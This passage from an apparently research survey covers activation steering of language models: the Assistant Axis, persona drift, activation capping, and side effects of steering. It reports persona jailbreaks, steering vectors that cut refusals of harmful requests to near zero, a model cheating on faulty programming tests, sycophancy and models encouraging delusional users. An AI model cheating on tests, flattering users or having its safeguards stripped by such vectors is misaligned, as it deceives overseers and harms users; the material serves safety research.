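Sun and colleagues propose that steering affects refusals by directly changing the odds of a reply's opening words, and that this has little to do with mood. Refusals typically start with words such as "I can't", and helpful replies with words such as "Here". Steering can change these odds because the output vectors for the refusal words lie slightly toward low valence and low arousal. To test this, they recorded the scores of 21 such tokens at the start of the reply and held them at those values for the rest of it. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while holding 21 random tokens changed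 nothing.

The random-token control is weaker than it looks because the model would probably hardly ever use those tokens anyway. Holding a very likely opening word such as "I" at its initial score throughout a reply could also produce broken text, which a classifier wouldn't count as a refusal. The simpler evidence is that arousal steering steadily shifted the odds of the opening words, and the refusal rate changed with them.

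The same method had a weaker effect in Qwen3 14B. Even at about seven times the strength, it reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 89.5% to 67.0%, although the text stayed normal.

### Hundreds of roles and one main axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the Valence-Assent Axis, studied characters instead of emotions in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive, and answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. As with persona vectors, each role's vector was the average activation over the answers that a judge model accepted.

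Only 4 to 19 axes, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among the vectors. In all three models, the main axis ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end of this axis and somewhere in the middle of the other leading axes.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of all role vectors. This difference points in a similar direction to the main axis of variation, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

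Part of the axis exists before chat training. Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. The Assistant seems to get some of its features from helpful people in the pretraining text.

### Toward and away from the Assistant

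To test the axis, Lu and colleagues gave the models roles such as economist or debugger, then asked them who they were. Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still identified themselves as an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen answered that it was born in São Paulo, or that it was a software developer called Alex Carter. Llama took on new identities most often, and Gemma's were mostly nonhuman. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

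Like the preference direction learned from task choices, the axis affects how fully a model adopts a character, while the prompt mostly determines which character it adopts.

Steering toward the Assistant made the models harder to misuse. The test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3 to 88.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% of the same kinds of request without a persona. Steering cut the jailbreak success rate significantly, and the models mostly redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing outright.

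Single role vectors can change a trait as well. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took the vectors that Lu and colleagues released for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, and added them while Gemma and Qwen answered two-option questions about philosophy. Although these vectors were built without data on sycophancy, they lowered the models' preference for the user's opinion. The average reduction was 68% as large in Gemma, and 98% as large in Qwen, as the reduction from a vector built for this purpose from multiple-choice questions.

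The Qwen result is less impressive when compared with its control. Random vectors of the same size also made Qwen less sycophantic, and their effects varied so much that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma, the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond it.

A role's name also did not reliably predict how its vector would affect sycophancy. Vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase it. Adding the vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting them reduced it. A steered model can also sound more independent without changing its answer. In one example, the skeptic vector made Gemma write that it "must respectfully disagree" with a user's philosophy, but its choice between the two options stayed the same.

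### Drift during a conversation

A model can also move along the Assistant Axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and measured the position of every reply. The tested models stayed near the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved steadily away when the user described emotional troubles as if to a therapist or pressed them about their own consciousness. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift.

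The data fit an immediate response to the user's latest message better than a drift that builds up by itself. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. A request for a checklist moved the model back toward the Assistant, and a demand to say what it really feels moved it away. Conversations about consciousness may drift simply because the user's messages become more extreme.

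Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts whether a model will answer harmful requests. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The model's position in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. First-turn replies close to the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen complied much more often as the demon.

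### Capping the activations

Adding the axis at every token would counteract drift, but it would also push replies that need no correction. Anthropic, in its own account of the research, warns that constant steering could damage the model's capabilities. Lu and colleagues therefore used activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is a chosen threshold, capping replaces the activation h with

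h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v.

The dot product h·v is the activation's position along the axis. The "cap" raises any position below τ to exactly τ and leaves the activation unchanged otherwise, so despite its name it is a lower limit here. The following example uses invented positions to compare a threshold of 10 with a constant push of 4.

| Position before | After constant addition | After capping |
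|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |

Adding the same amount of the direction to every reply shifts those that were already fine and still leaves the worst one short of the threshold. Capping adjusts the size of the shift to how far each reply has drifted.

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues tried several thresholds and ranges of layers. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. These settings reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's account gives the figure as "roughly 50%". Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly.

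These results are strong, but the researchers chose the settings based on their results on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be luck. Even the lowest jailbreak rate, 65.3%, would still be about 26% after a 60% reduction, far above the rate without a jailbreak.

Capping may also act more often than its description implies. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of positions across all the role-playing and default answers. Lu and colleagues note that this is close to the Assistant's own average. If so, a good share of ordinary Assistant text must fall below the threshold and get a small push. Judging by the capability scores, this seems to do little harm.

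In the case studies, the uncapped models called a user with growing delusions a pioneer and encouraged isolated users to withdraw further. With capping, the models hedged or suggested contact with other people. The researchers replayed the same user messages in both versions, so the users' later messages responded to replies that the capped model had never given. This keeps the comparison controlled, but it can't show how a conversation with the capped model would have developed.

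A threshold chosen in one setting may be wrong in another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. The default Assistant was above the English threshold on average only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping at that threshold would raise even the model's normal replies along the axis, much as constant steering does, and most of all in languages with little training text.

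The direction itself was more robust. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen while it answered harmful requests paired with a persona jailbreak in nine languages. The rate of harmful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9% at a coefficient of 0.75 and rose to 57.7% at −0.50. Steering away from the Assistant with a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did, even though the cosine similarity between the English axis and the others was as low as 0.38 (for Swahili).

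Capping is not always better than constant addition. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared the two methods in Qwen3.5 27B on programming tasks with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating. Without steering, the model cheated in 27% of cases. They computed a direction from moments when the model decided to cheat or declined to, then capped how far activations could move toward cheating. This lowered the rate to 3% or less without a significant loss on ordinary problems. Constantly adding a vector trained to prevent cheating worked best, eliminating cheating and raising the share of ordinary problems solved from 75% to 82%. Simply putting written principles in the prompt lowered the cheating rate to 2%. The next section covers other ways to limit damage from steering, along with measurements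 of side effects.

Meek and colleagues also give a rare example of a direction from a specialised task that affects open-ended writing. They added the mean-difference direction from the programming sessions while the model wrote short stories in which the main character faces an awkward question. Steering toward cheating made the characters lie more often, and steering away from it made them somewhat more honest. The evidence is modest, with six story prompts and 20 stories for each prompt and steering strength, and the experiment tested how the characters behave, not whether the model itself deceives a user.

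### Larger models and closed weights

The results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that steering can change behavior in a commercial model, which was in doubt after the preference direction nearly failed in Qwen3.5 122B. But they don't show how steerability changes with size. Lu and colleagues' results don't show this either, because their three models differ in developer and training as well as size. All three are dense models without reasoning training, and Lu and colleagues note that none was at the frontier.

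Realism is the more useful addition. Drift appeared in conversations without a jailbreak, and a blackmail test scenario is much closer to real use than a questionnaire. But simulated users may press harder or persist longer than people do.

The weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are closed, so outsiders can't test its emotion vectors at other strengths, in new scenarios or against random directions. Sofroniew and colleagues also did not release their code or stories, and they described the layer they used only as about two-thirds of the way through the model. Hollowell had to generate new stories and fill in missing steps, and can't tell whether the remaining differences come from the model or from the reconstruction.

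The choice of stories alone can affect the results greatly. Van der Ben and colleagues tested two small open models, using one set of stories written by each model. Valence appeared clearly with both sets. In both models, though, the correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 with one set and passed 0.40 with the other. Neither replication included steering, so the evidence for effects on blackmail and reward hacking comes from Anthropic's own experiments.

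The Assistant Axis is much easier to check because the models, code and vectors are public. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the English axis for Qwen from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964.

Outsiders can still measure a closed model's behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and found that some lost their usual Assistant manner during long programming sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Programming had kept models close to the Assistant in Lu and colleagues' much shorter conversations, so session length or tool use may matter as much as the subject. In *ContextEcho*, a single reminder in the prompt largely restored the usual manner. It had a similar effect on models that had hardly drifted, so it probably resets the tone in general rather than undoing the cause of the drift.

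## Side effects on behaviour that steering was not aimed at

A vector that changes a model's persona can also change other behaviour. The model may write less fluently, lose knowledge, or become more willing to help with harmful requests. Related behaviours may shift too. For example, a model steered to be warmer may also flatter more. Budgets for lost capability and caps along the Assistant Axis, both described earlier, are meant to limit this damage, but researchers can only tune them against the effects they measure.

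### What the usual measurements miss

| Side effect | Usual measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fluency or capability | Perplexity, multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a judge's coherence score | Written replies that fall apart while multiple-choice scores hold |
| Changes in related behaviours | Test questions or a judge's rating for each behaviour | Behaviours that nobody thought to test |
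| Weaker safeguards | Share of harmful requests that the model answers | Incoherent replies, and requests worded unlike those in the test |

A model's capability score can stay almost unchanged even when steering makes its replies incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with persona vectors for six traits, including humour, sycophancy and chronic helplessness. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where a judge found that the replies no longer made sense. Perplexity did not reliably track the loss of coherence, and instruction-following scores declined only after coherence had dropped.

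Averages can also hide damage. If steering lowers one benchmark out of ten by 30 points and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average falls by only 3 points. If another benchmark rises by 30 points, the average doesn't change. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) reports a case of this from experiments on social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and this did not show in the aggregate scores.

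### Refusal, hallucination and bias in *SteeringSafety*

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025 and later revised, measured side effects on 18 datasets. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B toward one of five targets at a time:

- refusing fewer harmful requests, as a test of how robust the safeguards are;
- contradicting a supplied text less often;
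- making fewer unsupported factual claims;
- giving fewer stereotyped answers about people;
- agreeing less often with toxic statements about social groups.

They then measured the other four targets and four further areas: social behaviours (such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation), reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment.

All five steering methods use directions described earlier. Two remove a mean-difference direction from the activations, one adds a mean difference from multiple-choice answers, and two add a main axis of variation. For each method, Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best on validation data, excluding any setting whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1.

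They measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed. For side effects, which they call entanglement, they used

E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ),

where y_d and y′_d are the scores on secondary dataset d before and after steering, and n is the number of such datasets. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling. But E doesn't distinguish an improvement from a deterioration, and it can't show how concentrated the changes are. With ten datasets, E is about 9.5 points if every score changes by 9.5, and also if one changes by 30 and the rest stay the same.

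| Steered target | Effect on the target | Notable side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, suppressed | Removing a mean-difference direction closed over half the gap in Llama and Qwen | More sycophancy and more attempts to prolong conversations; worse moral judgment in some models |
| Hallucination, reduced | Depended heavily on the model and method | Large swings in stereotyping and political views in Gemma and Llama |
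| Bias, reduced | Closed less than 20% of the gap | Unpredictable changes in hallucination in Gemma and Qwen |

Steering barely affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgment changed most, by more than 10% on average in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The largest deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

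The contrast between reasoning and social behaviour may be partly due to how each was tested. The main reasoning questions were multiple choice, whereas a judge rated social behaviours in written replies. Raj's mathematics test suggested that steering can damage written working while leaving multiple-choice scores intact. The reasoning result therefore shows that steered models can still choose the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can write out a long argument.

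The link between refusal and sycophancy is more credible because Sun and colleagues also found it when they steered Llama along arousal, which made the model refuse less and agree with users more. Reducing a model's ability to refuse requests may also reduce its ability to disagree with opinions.

Siu and colleagues also divide each method's success by its entanglement, but this ratio can be high even when a method has very little effect. One method scored 8.37 for reducing bias in Qwen, close to the best score for suppressing refusal (9.68), although no method closed even a fifth of the gap on bias.

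### One vector, dozens of changed behaviours

Steering one everyday behaviour also changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 such behaviours, including concision, initiative and admitting uncertainty, and computed a mean-difference vector for each. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths that left the text intact. A judge scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, and the researchers measured each effect as the slope of the score against steering strength.

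On average, each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

About 64% of the variance in these effects followed one pattern, in which steering made replies either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. The main pattern in unsteered replies explained only 8.6 to 10% of the variance, so the judge's habits can't be the main cause. Reply length explained at most 19% of the effects.

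This seriously complicates research on personas. If many vectors make a model's replies more elaborate, they will raise the score of any trait that a judge associates with elaborate replies, and the result will look like successful transfer. Using random directions as a control doesn't rule this out, because they hardly change how elaborate the replies are. A better control would use vectors computed from the same prompts with the labels shuffled, as Raj did for multiple-choice questions.

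Many of the effects were also asymmetric. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. As in Raj's experiments, the cosine between two vectors predicted the effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of their variance. A low cosine with the refusal direction was not evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

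Ong and colleagues had more success predicting side effects from unsteered text alone. They fitted a map that predicts how changing the activations at one layer will affect those a few layers later, then applied a probe for the other behaviour to the result. When the method predicted a large side effect, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases. This is accurate enough to help choose what to test, but far too unreliable to replace testing.

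### Safeguards that pass the standard checks

A model can pass every routine check after steering and still have weaker safeguards. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, presented at the EACL conference, steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three requirements for a precise intervention:

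- general specificity, meaning that fluency and unrelated abilities survive;
- control specificity, meaning that the model still refuses requests that really are harmful;
- robust specificity, meaning that it also refuses them when the user adds text designed to get around its safeguards.

The researchers tested five ways of computing a steering direction. The table gives the changes for one of them, the mean difference, in percentage points. They included examples of refusing harmful requests when they computed this direction, to preserve that behaviour.

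| Model | Answers harmless requests | MMLU accuracy | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +10 | −3 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +18 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

Steering worked without statistically significant losses on MMLU. Safety on plain harmful requests was mostly preserved, although it dropped significantly in Llama 3.2 3B. Under adversarial prompts, safety fell in all four models, and the other four methods also tended to reduce it.

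The check on plain harmful requests was easier to pass than it appears, because Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best separated answers to harmless requests from answers to harmful ones. This selected for good behaviour on plain harmful requests but did nothing to protect the model against adversarial ones.

In Qwen, adversarially worded harmful requests produced activations close to those of harmless requests, which may explain why robustness fell. A direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will also affect the disguised harmful ones.

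Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem outside refusal. They steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models did so more often, and their answers without a document remained accurate. But irrelevant or misleading text also influenced them more.

### Personas that suppress refusal

The interventions above targeted refusal or factual accuracy, but persona vectors can also weaken safeguards. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a vector for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Adding it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. The cosine between this vector and the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the vector is not simply the refusal direction reversed.

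Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. About 42% of the steered Llama model's replies complied and 56% were degenerate text. One standard harm score averaged only 0.07 out of 1, which on its own would make the model look nearly safe. Zhong and Li therefore sorted replies into refusals, compliant answers and degenerate text, which shows how often the model complied and how often its output broke down. Reporting only refusals would lead to the opposite mistake of treating every degenerate reply as dangerous.

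Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal that its earlier layers have already computed. In Llama, removing the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at that layer just undoes the steering, so removing it two layers later is a better test, and this still restored refusals to 85.9%. The suppression therefore depends on the persona direction. Its location is less certain, because a vector added late in the network can't affect earlier layers, so they could only have found a late effect.

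Steering can also weaken refusal even when the target persona is meant to be cooperative and dependable. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this persona was among the safest of 25 Big Five personas when described in Llama 3.1 8B's prompt, but the least safe when produced by steering. After the researchers matched how strongly each method expressed the persona on harmless prompts, 3.8% of replies were unsafe with the prompt and 81.8% with steering. The unsafe replies were coherent, so damaged text doesn't explain the result. Testing the safety of a prompted persona evidently can't replace testing the steered one.

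Steering appeared much safer in the larger models. Averaged over the personas, unsafe replies rose to 61.8% in Llama but only 10.8% in Gemma 3 27B and 3.5% in Qwen3.5 27B. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger models' safety mechanisms resist steering, but a simpler explanation may be that the steering was weaker relative to the models' activations. They scaled every trait direction to length one and used the same coefficient in each model, although the typical size of activations varies enormously between model families. The same steering could therefore transform Llama's behaviour and have a negligible effect on Gemma's. Matching the strength of the persona in every model, as they did in Llama, would distinguish between these explanations.

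### Adding the vector during training

Developers can also use persona vectors during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout training on data that shows the trait, then remove the vector. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the data. Inoculation prompts, which make bad training examples unsurprising, work in a similar way.

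Earlier work recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what happened to refusals. They used sycophancy and hallucination vectors in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B under three conditions:

- fine-tuning on data that shows the trait, without steering;
- the same fine-tuning with the vector added, at coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25;
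- subtracting the vector from the original model while it writes, without fine-tuning.

The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Without steering, trait scores after fine-tuning ranged from 89% to 100%.

| Trait in the training data | Model | Harmful answers, coefficient 0 | Harmful answers, coefficient 3 | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
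|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination, and in this case the side effect made the models safer. MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of coefficients, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, so the change in refusals would not have been visible from either measure.

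Much of the improvement probably came from preventing damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had left the models far more willing to answer harmful requests than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data had. If the hallucination examples teach a model to answer everything confidently, the weights would need to change less when a vector already pushes the model that way during training. The audit doesn't report a control with a random vector added during training, which would show whether the hallucination vector is needed to prevent the damage.

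For sycophancy, the result depended on the safety test. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no overall change, results on a second benchmark improved from 67% to 61%, and unsafe answers on a third rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small changes such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could be noise.

The audit doesn't establish whether preventative steering is safer than ordinary steering, because Tang and colleagues ran the safety tests only on the fine-tuned models. Subtracting the vector from the original models lowered trait scores to below 6%, usually with little loss of coherence, but those models had never learned the trait from the training data.

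### A month of conversations with a steered model

In nearly all the evidence so far, researchers write the prompts and other models rate the replies. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead had people talk to a steered Llama 3.1 70B for a month. They used a vector for relationship-seeking, which covers warmth, humour, claims of feelings or experiences, and interest in a bond with the user.

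The vector was trained on 15,896 examples, many from conversations with several turns, rather than computed as a mean difference. Training adjusted the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely than distant ones, and subtracting it did the reverse.

Before the trial, the steered model was tested on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics, instruction-following and safety. At coefficients between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. An automatic judge rated the steered model about 0.2 points less coherent, on a 10-point scale, than two commercial models with persona prompts. In a calibration study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the coefficient rose, with no significant trend in coherence at the strengths used in the trial.

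Sycophancy was the exception, rising from 36.9% at a coefficient of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. If the other 11 benchmarks had not changed, this rise would have moved the average of the 12 by only about four points.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five coefficients from −1 to 1. The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (positive coefficients) with those who had a distant one (negative coefficients), on scales from 0 to 100.

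| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Seeing the model as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

The relationship-seeking model's advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while people's sadness at the weekly parting increased. After a month, there was no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. Most effects on attachment peaked at a coefficient of 0.5, and people liked the most intense version less.

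The trial gives strong evidence that steering can maintain a persona across repeated conversations with real users. When simulated users asked the model to change its style, the steered model's persona rating moved by less than 0.25 points out of 10, while the ratings of prompted personas fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points. But the vector came from examples of the persona itself, so the trial doesn't test whether a direction from a narrow task would work as well.

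The rise in sycophancy also makes it harder to explain the effects on people. Participants who talked to the warmer model probably received more flattery, and flattery alone could make someone feel understood. Kirk and colleagues could test this by adding a second vector that lowers sycophancy while keeping the model warm. The participants were paid and talked about assigned subjects, so people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

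### Steering three attention heads

One way to reduce damage is to change less of the model. Izawa and colleagues suspected that adding a vector to the residual stream also amplifies material unrelated to the persona, so they looked for the attention heads that produce the persona.

For head i in a layer, let uᵢ be the mean difference between its outputs on answers with and without the trait, expressed in the same space as the residual stream. Let u be the sum of these vectors over all heads. The contribution of each head is then

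sᵢ = uᵢ·u.

Three attention heads in a single layer stood out for all six traits, in both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply reduced the persona that a prompt had produced, while disabling random heads did not.

The researchers then steered only those three heads and compared this with steering the residual stream. They raised and lowered each of the six traits, making 12 tests per model, and measured average trait control while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the heads did best in 11 of the 12 tests in Qwen and 9 in Llama. For humour in Qwen, the heads scored 60.7 and the usual position in the residual stream scored 17.8. The comparison is fair to both methods because it holds them to the same coherence limit instead of the same coefficient.

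The exceptions were attempts to raise undesirable traits in Llama. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, while steering the residual stream just after the attention layer scored 56.3. Steering the heads to raise such traits also sometimes reduced MMLU or instruction-following scores more than steering the residual stream did.

Steering that keeps the output more coherent could still easily disturb traits it was not aimed at, because the same three heads contributed most to every trait. The experiments did not measure refusals. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, similar heads were spread over several layers, which may make the method harder to use in larger models.

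### Steering only when it seems necessary

Another remedy is to leave the model alone when it doesn't need steering. Conditional steering replaces the usual addition with

h′ = h + α g(h) v,

where g(h) is a gate between 0 and 1. One common method, CAST, opens the gate fully when the activation is similar enough to a reference direction for the unwanted situation. Another, DSAS, uses a probe to open it by degrees.

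In *SteeringSafety*, removing the limit on KL divergence made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective, but often more than doubled entanglement, the measure of side effects on other behaviours. Conditional steering kept most or all of that effectiveness with much smaller side effects. For refusal, entanglement returned almost to its level with the limit in place. But for bias, the condition triggered steering too often because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it. Some serious side effects remained. When Siu and colleagues conditionally steered Llama to stop contradicting supplied texts, it refused fewer harmful requests, gave more biased answers and made worse moral judgments.

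*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) made the intervention more selective by also choosing which entries of the activation to change. It changes an entry only if its values clearly differ between wanted and unwanted examples and its current value looks more like the unwanted ones. In Gemma 3 4B, with a fixed limit on lost capability, toxic continuations fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS alone and to 0.48% with both kinds of selection.

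Fereidouni and colleagues tested capabilities using MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia. A gate for toxic text should stay mostly closed on both, so good scores show that the method leaves unrelated text alone, but not that replies remain coherent during steering. The researchers tested the method only on toxicity and the removal of topics such as football, in two models of up to 4 billion parameters.

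Conditional steering is better suited to suppressing an unwanted trait than to maintaining a persona. A cheerful or formal persona should show in nearly every reply, so steering would almost always be on and its side effects would remain. A developer could instead turn steering off for harmful requests, to keep a persona vector from weakening refusals. That would probably help with openly harmful requests, but steering might stay on for adversarial ones, because their activations were similar to those of harmless requests in Goyal and Daumé's experiment.
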